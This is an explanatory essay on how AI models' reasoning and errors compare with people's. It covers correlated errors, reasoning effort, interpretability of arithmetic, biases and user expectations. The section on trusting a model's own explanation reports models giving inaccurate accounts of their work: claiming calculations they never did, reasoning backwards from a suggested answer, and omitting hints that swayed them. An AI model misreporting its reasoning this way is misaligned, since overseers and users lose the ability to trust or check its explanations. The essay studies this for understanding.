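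| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 13.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 14.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 16.6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 19.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 26.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 80.1 |

The top five models score between 96% and 98% on a single attempt but average only 85.8% when all 16 attempts in a family must succeed. All five succeed at least once in every family, so they rarely lack the skill altogether. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family, its failures were usually all on one of the four prompts.

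GPT-6.2 Astra was more reliable over repeated attempts than its single-attempt score would suggest. If each attempt had an independent 2.2% chance of failing, the model would get through 16 in a row only about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time because its failures were concentrated on a few prompts that it nearly always got wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the lost reliability comes from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, where asking again can't help. The other half comes from prompts that a model sometimes got right, where a second attempt might at least reveal the problem.

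### What people find hard and what models find hard

The order of the categories by difficulty was reversed between people and models. People did worst on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76%) and best on vision (84%), while models did best on mathematical and algorithmic questions (98%) and worst on vision (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would be an exact reversal. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but models almost always got it right. Counting objects was among the easiest for people and among the hardest for models.

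Kelly and colleagues compare only the order of the categories. The human percentages cover all 315 candidate questions and the model percentages only the 136 that survived, and the writers had chosen every question because it made some model fail. The percentages therefore don't show that people are worse than models at mathematics or that the two are equal at vision. Choosing questions this way may have affected even the order. Models rarely fail at logical deduction, so a writer who needs one to fail may have to write a more intricate question, which people are also likely to get wrong. The difference in question sets doesn't explain the order, though, because the five models used in the selection showed the same order on all 315 candidates.

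The results for individual questions are similar. Models scored 89% on the original questions that all four people solved and 93% on those that only three solved, so a question being easy for people did not indicate that it would be easy for models. At least one model failed at least once on 60 of the 86 originals that all four people solved.

Most of the models' wrong answers (73%) came from misreading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow pointed. Extra reasoning did little to prevent these errors. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its 16-attempt score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical questions but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision questions.

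The exam did not test how reliable people are, since each person tried an original once and never saw the variants. People's average error rate in the human check was 9.2%. If someone had that chance of a slip on every attempt, independent of the others, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Real slips may cluster, and a careful person might do much better, but the study gives no reason to think that people would beat GPT-6.2 Astra on the exam's strictest measure.

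### Mistakes that models share with one another

In one of the exam's spatial-reasoning families, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, although they came from three competing companies. Such shared failures are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among the three wrong options.

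Unlike κ, this measure takes into account whether two wrong answers are the same. κ counts them as agreement even if one doctor says flu and the other says appendicitis. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Later work found that stronger models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91% to 93% accurate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

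A standard formula turns such a correlation into the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

In this formula, *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The result for these three models is about 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies that had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, compared with 5.8 for human annotators. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such question. The best single model matched or beat the whole panel. Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these "errors" may be defensible minority readings that the models share.

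### The value of a second opinion

If two doctors each misdiagnose 10% of patients and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about only 1% of patients (0.1 × 0.1). For the other patients, at least one doctor is right, and any disagreement is a reason to look again. Suppose a hospital instead gets both opinions from the same model, which misdiagnoses only 8% of patients. The model is more accurate than either doctor, but if it repeats its errors, both opinions will be wrong about 8% of patients, or 800 in every 10,000 instead of 100.

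Most real pairs lie between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for the share of cases on which both are wrong:

both wrong = *ab* + *r* · √(*a*(1 − *a*) · *b*(1 − *b*))

Here *a* and *b* are the two error rates, and *r* is again the correlation between the errors. The table applies the formula to several pairs. The 0.68 comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), which measured how much copies of the same model share errors in forecasting. The correlations come from different tasks, none of them medical, so the results are only illustrations.

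| Source of the two opinions | Each is wrong | Correlation | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doctors with unrelated errors | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Two doctors as alike as the viewers in the 2020 picture test | 10% | 0.33 | 4.0% |
| Two models from different companies | 8% | 0.56 | 4.8% |
| Two copies of one model | 8% | 0.68 | 5.6% |
| One model that always repeats itself | 8% | 1 | 8.0% |

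Doctors learn from the same textbooks and find the same rare diseases hard, so they probably share errors, as models do. This weakens the usual contrast between people and machines, and a second doctor may help much less than if the two made errors independently. Whether two doctors are a better safeguard than two models depends on how correlated the doctors' errors are, which someone would have to measure in the clinic.

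Choosing a second model from a different company also reduces shared errors less than the drop in correlation suggests. In Gorbett's tests of 15 models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but cut the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' judgements, the rate rose slightly. A lower correlation reduces only the shared errors beyond those expected by chance, and two inaccurate models will often be wrong together by chance. Choosing a more accurate second model may therefore reduce shared errors more than choosing a less similar one.

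A model can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, answered difficult science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

The number of people affected also grows when many institutions rely on similar models. A doctor who repeatedly makes the same mistake affects only their own patients, who can get a second opinion elsewhere. If every hospital in a city uses the same model, the second opinion may be wrong in the same way. Kim and colleagues simulated this for hiring, using real CVs and 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly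 chosen language model, about 20% got none. Good human recruiters would presumably have rejected some of those applicants too, so shared error accounts for only part of the 20%.

### Which errors are worse, and what causes them

Error consistency can reveal a large difference between two decision-makers with the same accuracy, but it weights every error equally. Two models might each share seven of a doctor's 10 errors. If the first model's other three errors are misnamed rashes and the second's are missed heart attacks, both still have an error consistency (κ) of 0.67. To choose between them, a hospital has to read the cases and decide how much harm each error would do. A model can also lower its κ by correctly diagnosing cases the doctor gets wrong, so a low κ isn't a fault in itself.

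The causes of overlapping errors are also hard to identify. Two decision-makers may appear to share an error when both were right and the answer key was wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But even good forecasters working separately would show some correlation, because when something unlikely happens, everyone who sensibly called it unlikely is wrong in the same direction.

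A high κ also doesn't establish that a machine works as a person does. Imagen, a model built to generate images, matched people's errors unusually well, with a κ of 0.31. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to Imagen shrinking every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. That is a simpler explanation than the one some researchers had suspected, that learning to generate images had made its vision more human. Blurring the pictures was enough to raise an ordinary recognition model's κ from 0.28 to 0.37, not far below the 0.43 between people.

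Blurring also lowered that model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, matching people's accuracy, which makes a higher κ easier to reach. Wolff and colleagues think the main reason for the higher κ is that the human eye and brain also lose fine detail when a picture appears for only a fifth of a second. They could test this only by changing the pictures and measuring again, because the original κ fit either explanation.

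## Do machines reach their answers by the same steps as people?

Error consistency shows which cases two decision-makers get wrong, but not why. Explaining the pattern requires process evidence, which is evidence about how a person or machine reached an answer. Researchers collect four main kinds, and the example of a child correctly adding 36 and 59 can illustrate them all.

A teacher can ask the child how she did the sum. Her account is a useful clue, but she may describe the method she learned at school after using a different one. The teacher can also time her. If she takes longer on sums that require carrying a 1, she probably carries, although those sums may be harder for other reasons. Changing 36 + 59 to 37 + 59 tests whether she has merely memorised the answer. If she has, she won't know the new one, but a correct answer doesn't show which of several other methods she used.

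The last option is to examine the internal process directly. Nobody can follow a sum through a child's brain in enough detail, but researchers can record the numbers inside an openly available language model, alter some of them and see whether the answer changes. If it does, that is the best evidence that the altered part of the model helps to produce the answer, though researchers still have to work out what that part does.

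### Questions that take both people and models longer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can use the length of this text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), as a rough measure of effort and compare it with the time a person takes. De Varda and colleagues (2025) found in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* that token counts and human times rose together across seven kinds of reasoning task.

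Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, extended the comparison to abduction, choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease from symptoms. Arthur chose abduction because the form of a logic puzzle can reveal how hard it is, so a model might write more about hard-looking puzzles without doing any extra work.

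Each of the 160 questions gave the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and the performers later have to pretend that something was part of the act. The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, not that he jumped up in front of everyone. The 120 participants answered 40 questions each, and eight models answered all 160.

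Long questions take longer to read, so Arthur first removed the part of the human times and the token counts that question length could explain. The table shows the correlation between the remaining parts. The last column is the correlation squared, which is the share of the remaining variation in human times that the model's token counts account for.

| Model | Correlation with human time | Share of variation |
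|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 | 17% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 11% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.30 | 9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not trained for reasoning) | 0.20 | 4% |

These figures come from a single run of each model, so they probably understate the resemblance. When Arthur averaged 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B at the randomness setting its maker recommends, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. It is less clear that training for reasoning increases the resemblance, because the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 was small enough to be due to chance.

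People and models also tended to fail on the same questions. People were right 84.6% of the time on questions that at least three quarters of the models got right, but only 48.7% of the time on questions that at least three quarters got wrong. Arthur argues that models reciting memorised answers would not have shared people's errors. That is reasonable, but 48.7% is also about what guessing would give on a two-option question, so some of these questions may have had doubtful official answers.

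People and models can show similar patterns without working in the same way, just as a lift and a person on the stairs both take longer to reach higher floors. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov and colleagues (2026) raised this kind of objection to the earlier study. Arthur largely accepts it and claims only that people and models may work under similar constraints. For example, a story with many possible explanations gives any solver more to consider. Arthur also warns that the result is no reason to trust a model more.

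### One word that misleads people and models

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* tested 142 people and 46 models on everyday questions that differed in small ways. One question asked whether coffee on the table gets warmer or colder when Ali turns on the stove. 79% of people correctly answered that it gets colder. When the researchers changed the coffee to stew, fewer than 1% answered colder.

The models were sensitive to the same sorts of change as people. A small Google model, gemma-4-12b, matched people most closely. Its results correlated with people's at 0.89 across the 22 groups of questions in the main test. The correlation was 0.40 on the questions that differed only in an irrelevant word, such as coffee or stew.

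When the researchers had a second group of people retry the questions they had missed, they tended to repeat their mistakes and could give reasons for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the human errors. But the stew question may not measure reasoning about heat. Guessing would have produced 50% correct answers, so a score below 1% means nearly everyone understood the question the same way. They probably assumed Ali had turned on the stove to heat the stew, since there would otherwise be no reason to mention the stove. A model that learned from human writing could easily have picked up the same assumption.

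The researchers then looked inside the models at attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some heads responded mainly to relations that determine the answer, such as whether something is north or south of Ali, and others mainly to details that shouldn't matter, such as whether that thing is a painting or a mountain. Switching off the heads that track details quickly made gemma-4-12b less like people. Switching off the heads that track relations reduced the resemblance less than switching off heads at random. The combined results for 15 models showed the same pattern.

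The researchers conclude that these models resemble people because they match patterns, and that people do much the same when they reason about everyday events. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger, because the researchers could switch off parts of the models but couldn't do the same to the participants. The resemblance weakened in stronger models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 87%, compared with 71% for people, and both models' answers were less like people's because they avoided common human mistakes.

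### Answers that depend on how likely they sound

Language models begin their training by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, mostly from the Internet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that this would make models more accurate when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Anyone who counts back letter by letter can decode a strange sentence as accurately as an ordinary one. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

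GPT-4's mistakes also differ from a person's. Given a message with a shift of 12 places, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." A person who miscounted would usually end up with a misspelled word, but GPT-4 produced a fluent sentence with a different meaning. It decoded the same sentence correctly with a shift of 13, which is over 100 times more common online. Similarly, it could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it could not multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31.

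People also guess the end of a familiar phrase, so the likelihood of a message may affect human codebreakers to some extent. McCoy and colleagues argue more broadly that tests designed for people can miss weaknesses that people don't have. For example, few examiners would think to check whether a candidate who can convert temperatures can also apply the same kind of formula with different numbers.

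Training for reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely. It was much better than earlier models at rare tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. It was 99.9% accurate with second letters and 100% accurate with first letters, but it used far more tokens for second letters.

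Current models would probably score higher, but even perfect accuracy wouldn't prove that the effect had disappeared, because o1 used more computation on the rare acronyms even though it almost never got them wrong.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model runs two calculations in parallel. One roughly estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, and gets about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

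When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model how it had found the answer, the model's reply described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. They found no sign that the model had used this method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but it developed its own internal method for doing them during training because nobody had shown it one.

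The researchers confirmed part of this account by changing the model's internal activity. The component that combines a final 6 with a final 9 was also active when the model predicted dates in lists of academic references. Volume 36 of a journal that started in 1960 appears in 1995, because 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

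The method resembles human addition in some ways. People also memorise the sums of single digits, and many would add 36 and 60 and then subtract 1. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, describes a stranger method. It finds that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a spiral, and proposes that they add by rotating those points, like the hand of a clock. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, also adds using circular representations. These accounts may overlap, since a number's position on a ten-hour clock corresponds to its last digit.

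Lindsey and colleagues also found steps that a doctor would recognise. They gave the model a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver results, and asked what single other symptom to check for. The model suggested disturbed vision. The question did not mention pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but components that represent it had become active inside the model. When the researchers suppressed them, its answer changed to loss of appetite, which would suggest gallbladder trouble.

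These examples are selected successes. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations captured a small part of the computation. The tracing also relies on a simplified copy of the model, so it is important to check its results by changing the original model, as in the journal example.

### Can a model's own explanation be trusted?

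The main weakness of process evidence is that a model's written reasons, the easiest kind to collect, may not describe what produced the answer. This mismatch was harmless in the addition example because the answer was right. Anthropic also gave the model a hard problem involving the cosine of a large number. The model wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led to it.

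Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out what changed its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Both models are from early 2025, so the rates may be different now.

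People don't reliably report their own reasoning either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. A fair comparison of the reasons people and machines give therefore has to question both.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* recommends scoring written reasoning separately for validity and faithfulness. Reasoning is valid if each step follows from the ones before, and faithful if the steps are the ones that led to the answer. The school method for adding 36 and 59 is valid, but it is an unfaithful account of what Claude did. A checker who reads only the text can judge validity but not faithfulness.

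Testing whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful to how it reached its answer requires changing the reasoning or the input and checking the answer again. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. It changed often on some tasks but hardly ever on others, which suggests that the model had little need of the written steps for the latter tasks. A hospital could run a similar test without access to a model's internals. If the model's explanation for recommending admission is a patient's low blood pressure, staff can change the reading to a normal one and ask again. If the recommendation stays the same and only the explanation changes, for example to the patient's age, low blood pressure probably wasn't the real reason.

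### Gambles and moral dilemmas

Psychologists have documented many biases in human decisions, and a machine that reasons the way people do should show the same ones. Tests of machines for these biases have so far given mixed results.

Suppose someone can choose between a certain $40 and a 50% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $50 on average, but many people take the $40. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to predict or simulate people's choices between such options. The models' answers were closer to the choice with the higher average value than to people's actual choices. The models lacked a human bias, or at least did not attribute it to people.

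People who watch somebody make a choice tend to assume that the choice was rational, and they infer the person's preferences on that basis. The models drew very similar inferences.

Many people would rather allow a harm than cause a smaller one, which psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models favoured doing nothing more strongly than a representative sample of 285 Americans did across 22 dilemmas. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", which people were not. Such a model might advise against reporting a colleague when asked whether to report him, and against staying silent when asked whether to stay silent.

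The researchers compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably caused both biases. People presumably acquire omission bias in some other way, perhaps because they feel more responsible for what they do than for what they let happen. The same bias can therefore have different causes in people and machines. If this training is the cause, the bias could also change with the next version of a model, so these findings are a poor guide to models released since the study.

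### Models trained to imitate people

Training a model directly on human choices should produce a much closer match. Binz and colleagues (2025) did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature*. They built a model called Centaur by further training a Llama model from Meta on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. The experiments covered gambling, memory, learning and other subjects.

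The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose choices they had left out of the training. It predicted those choices better than the original Llama and, in almost every experiment, better than the models psychologists had built for that particular task. It also did well when they changed the story around an experiment, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets. After training, its internal activity also predicted human brain scans better than before, although the researchers had not trained it on any scans.

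Critics accept that Centaur predicts people's choices but deny that this makes it a model of how people think. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol who also worked on the objection to the reaction-time study, and colleagues tested its short-term memory. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but Centaur repeated up to 256. It had not acquired the human limit, even though it had learned from records of what people remembered and forgot.

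Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the task description from Centaur's input or replaced it with misleading instructions. On some tasks, Centaur still predicted people's original choices better than the psychologists' models did. A participant without the instructions would not have known what to do, so Centaur must have relied partly on other patterns in the records, such as people's habit of repeating a choice.

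The same issue arose earlier with Goldberg's formulas, whose success didn't mean that the clinicians were multiplying test scores by fixed weights. Centaur may still be useful to a psychologist who wants to test an experiment before paying participants, as long as the experiment resembles those it was trained on.

A study of vision suggests caution about the brain scans too. InternetUA's *ШІ виявився не таким схожим на людський мозок, як вважали вчені* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes how researchers at York University compared image-recognition networks with recordings from neurons. The networks' internal activity predicted the neurons' responses fairly well, but the neurons were much worse at predicting many features of the networks. The researchers found no such imbalance between one brain and another. The networks apparently do what the neurons do and also much that brains don't,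 which the usual comparison would miss because it only tests how well networks predict neurons.

Some tests of whether machines resemble people don't examine how either reaches an answer. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 Turing-like tests, described in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, the preprint of a paper that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in October 2026. The researchers collected answers from 636 people and from AI systems on six tasks, including captioning pictures and holding a conversation. Then 1,916 human judges looked at one answer at a time and decided whether a person or a machine had produced it.

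In the conversation task, judges correctly identified people 66% of the time and machines 47% of the time, an average of 56.5%, when guessing would give 50%. In conversations between two machines, judges took Blenderbot, an early chatbot, for human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for people talking to each other.

Blenderbot is far weaker than current models, and across the study a system's ability to pass as human had little to do with its scores on standard tests. Simple programs that the researchers trained as judges spotted the machines much better than people did, so the answers differed in ways the human judges missed. Newer models are even harder for people to detect. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the psychologist Cameron Jones says it is relatively easy to prompt them to be indistinguishable from people in conversation.

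### Does it count as reasoning?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell recommends studying it with methods psychologists developed for babies and animals, which can't explain themselves either. Clever Hans, a horse in early-1900s Germany, is one warning. It seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, but a psychologist found that it failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse had been watching for small movements that people unknowingly made when the taps reached the right number.

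Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that newer language models reason, though not as people do. They think the phrase "stochastic parrot", which describes a model that recombines words without understanding them, suited earlier models. Unlike a parrot, a reasoning model can build on its own output. It can write down a step, use it to reach the next, notice a mistake and try another route. Kempt and Lavie therefore count this "simulated reasoning" as a limited form of reasoning, and would ask whether it is as good as human reasoning instead of how closely the two resemble each other.

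*Measuring AI Reasoning* defines reasoning as a search in which the results so far determine both the next step and when to stop. A language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't extend a search indefinitely within one token, but it can continue for as long as the problem requires by writing down intermediate results. On this definition, a model reasons if its written steps guide what it does next, so tests of whether those steps are faithful help determine whether it reasons.

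Felin and Holweg (2024), whom Kempt and Lavie discuss, make the opposing argument. They distinguish computation, which turns inputs into outputs, from causal reasoning, which starts from beliefs about how the world works. A person who has handled hot pans has expectations about what will happen and can reject a claim as impossible. A language model has only text and other data, so in their view it will confuse problems that look alike but have different causes. Kempt and Lavie accept that models lack this grounding in experience, which makes their reasoning brittle.

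Mitchell therefore agrees with Kempt and Lavie more than their titles suggest, since they all expect machines' internal workings to differ from ours. They disagree over whether reasoning requires experience of the world, which can be partly tested. If brittleness comes from a lack of experience, more training on text should not fix it, yet o1 handled rare versions of simple tasks far better than GPT-4 had. More such gains would weaken the argument from brittleness, but they would not persuade someone who regards experience as part of the meaning of "reasoning".

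## When does a difference from human reasoning matter?

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 correctly, but it uses a method that no school teaches. Whether the difference matters depends on how well the method works on other sums and what the model's users need to know about it.

### Is an unfamiliar method a defect?

Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a machine lacks a general ability whenever it solves a problem differently from people, however well it scores. They imagine a model that has learned a method of addition that works on any numbers but isn't the one people use. In their view, that model can add, whereas one that had memorised a huge table of sums could not, because it couldn't answer a sum missing from the table.

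The test of a method is whether it works on new cases. Claude Sonnet 4's rule for the middle colour in a row fails that test, and it would be just as bad if a person used it.

Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but only as a guide to what to look for. They are answering the objection that human thinking may be the only proper yardstick, since humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learned from human text. If the definition of an ability includes the way human brains carry it out, it rules out every machine before any experiment is done.

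The philosopher Cameron Buckner criticised a related habit in comparisons between people and animals, which he called "anthropofabulation". It combines human-centred definitions with an exaggerated idea of how well humans do. Machines are also compared with an idealised human. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did not know why they had chosen their stockings, yet a model that gives a false account of its own reasoning looks defective when compared with a person who always knows why they chose something.

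Mitchell and Ying and colleagues both argue that human-like reasoning still has a practical advantage, because people can anticipate, teach and correct it more easily. If a child's sum is 10 too low, a teacher can guess that she forgot to carry and remind her. But a teacher who saw GPT-4 wrongly decode a message as a fluent sentence about the apocalypse would not know what to correct.

But this is an argument for predictable machines, and resembling people is only one way for a machine to be predictable. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of calculators, which are superhuman at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. People rely on them without hesitation because they know what to expect.

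In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the comparison itself. She recounts a conference in September 2023 where she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who has warned about losing control of "superhuman" AI, why he used that word. She wanted to know how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. Vallor accepts that a machine can have superhuman speed or accuracy, but she objects that the word suggests something more than human and so hides the parts of being human that people care about.

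In a later passage, which Naavi reposts, Vallor discusses OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". She argues that this definition reduces human intelligence to whatever the market will pay for, and requires a machine only to produce more of it at a higher average quality.

Using "superhuman" only for a score on a stated task avoids confusion over the word. Vallor's point about output, which resembles Wachter's about the doorman, is harder to address because whoever picks the tasks also decides which parts of human judgement count. For example, an emergency doctor may keep an old man overnight because nobody is at home to look after him, but a test of diagnoses would not measure that decision.

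### Guessing where a model will succeed

Nobody can test a model on every question before using it, so people generalise from the answers they have seen. They do the same with one another. Someone who can solve college physics problems can almost certainly do school arithmetic, though they may know nothing about Japanese literature.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses about questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people saw no connection and left their estimate unchanged. Their revisions were regular enough that BERT, a small language model, could learn to predict them fairly well.

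These guesses matter because they determine which questions people give a model:

accuracy in use = Σ (share of the questions that are of type *i* × the model's accuracy on type *i*)

Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. The second model is more capable, but if its users conclude that it is good at mathematics in general and give it equal numbers of problems of all three kinds, a third of its answers will be wrong. The first model's users will see no errors, because they have noticed that it can do only arithmetic and give it nothing else.

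Real models produced similar surprises. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, calculated an economic quantity correctly but then got a line of basic arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one question about a soccer match but lost track in an almost identical question. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

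Vafa and colleagues used BERT to imitate people's guesses about whether a model would answer correctly, then compared how well those guesses fitted eight models. The fit was best for GPT-4 when users would rely on a model they thought at least 50% likely to be right, but worst for GPT-4 when users required 99%. The second ranking is weak evidence against GPT-4, since all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is more worrying that all the scores were low. At a 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt wrong answers, and by this estimate they would have given each model about a 60% chance of being right on the questions it failed.

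*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) offers the explanation that people expect a machine to find the same things hard as they do. The study used 414 school mathematics problems, on which ChatGPT 3.5 scored 82% and people 67%. How hard people found a problem had no bearing on whether ChatGPT solved it. Yet for every 10-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimates of ChatGPT's success by about 3 percentage points, compared with 6.5 points when they were predicting another person's results.

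Experience only partly corrected this. In another experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether a person or the AI should do a task, and saw the result each time. People succeeded on 78% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard tasks. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants ended up doing this and 34% gave the AI everything. When the researchers presented it as a plain black box, 73% ended up with the best policy and 15% gave the AI everything. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that making an AI seem human can lead people to expect it to find the same tasks easy or hard as a person would.

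The same expectation can lead people to reject a good tool. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot whose answers were mostly very helpful. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, explaining where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, while recommending a brand of baby food is a bizarre one. After seeing understandable mistakes, 49% of parents chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% after seeing bizarre ones.

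Anthis and colleagues expected a similar result but didn't find it. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Their average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

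One likely reason is that the diagrams appeared in rough order of difficulty, so participants could easily see where the tool went wrong. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept a machine with inhuman weaknesses if they can learn the pattern. That is harder with a language model. *Humanity's First Exam* found failures confined to one of four nearly identical prompts, which no user could learn from a handful of examples. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively, because users can't tell where it is reliable. People may also be slow to learn where an AI fails. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

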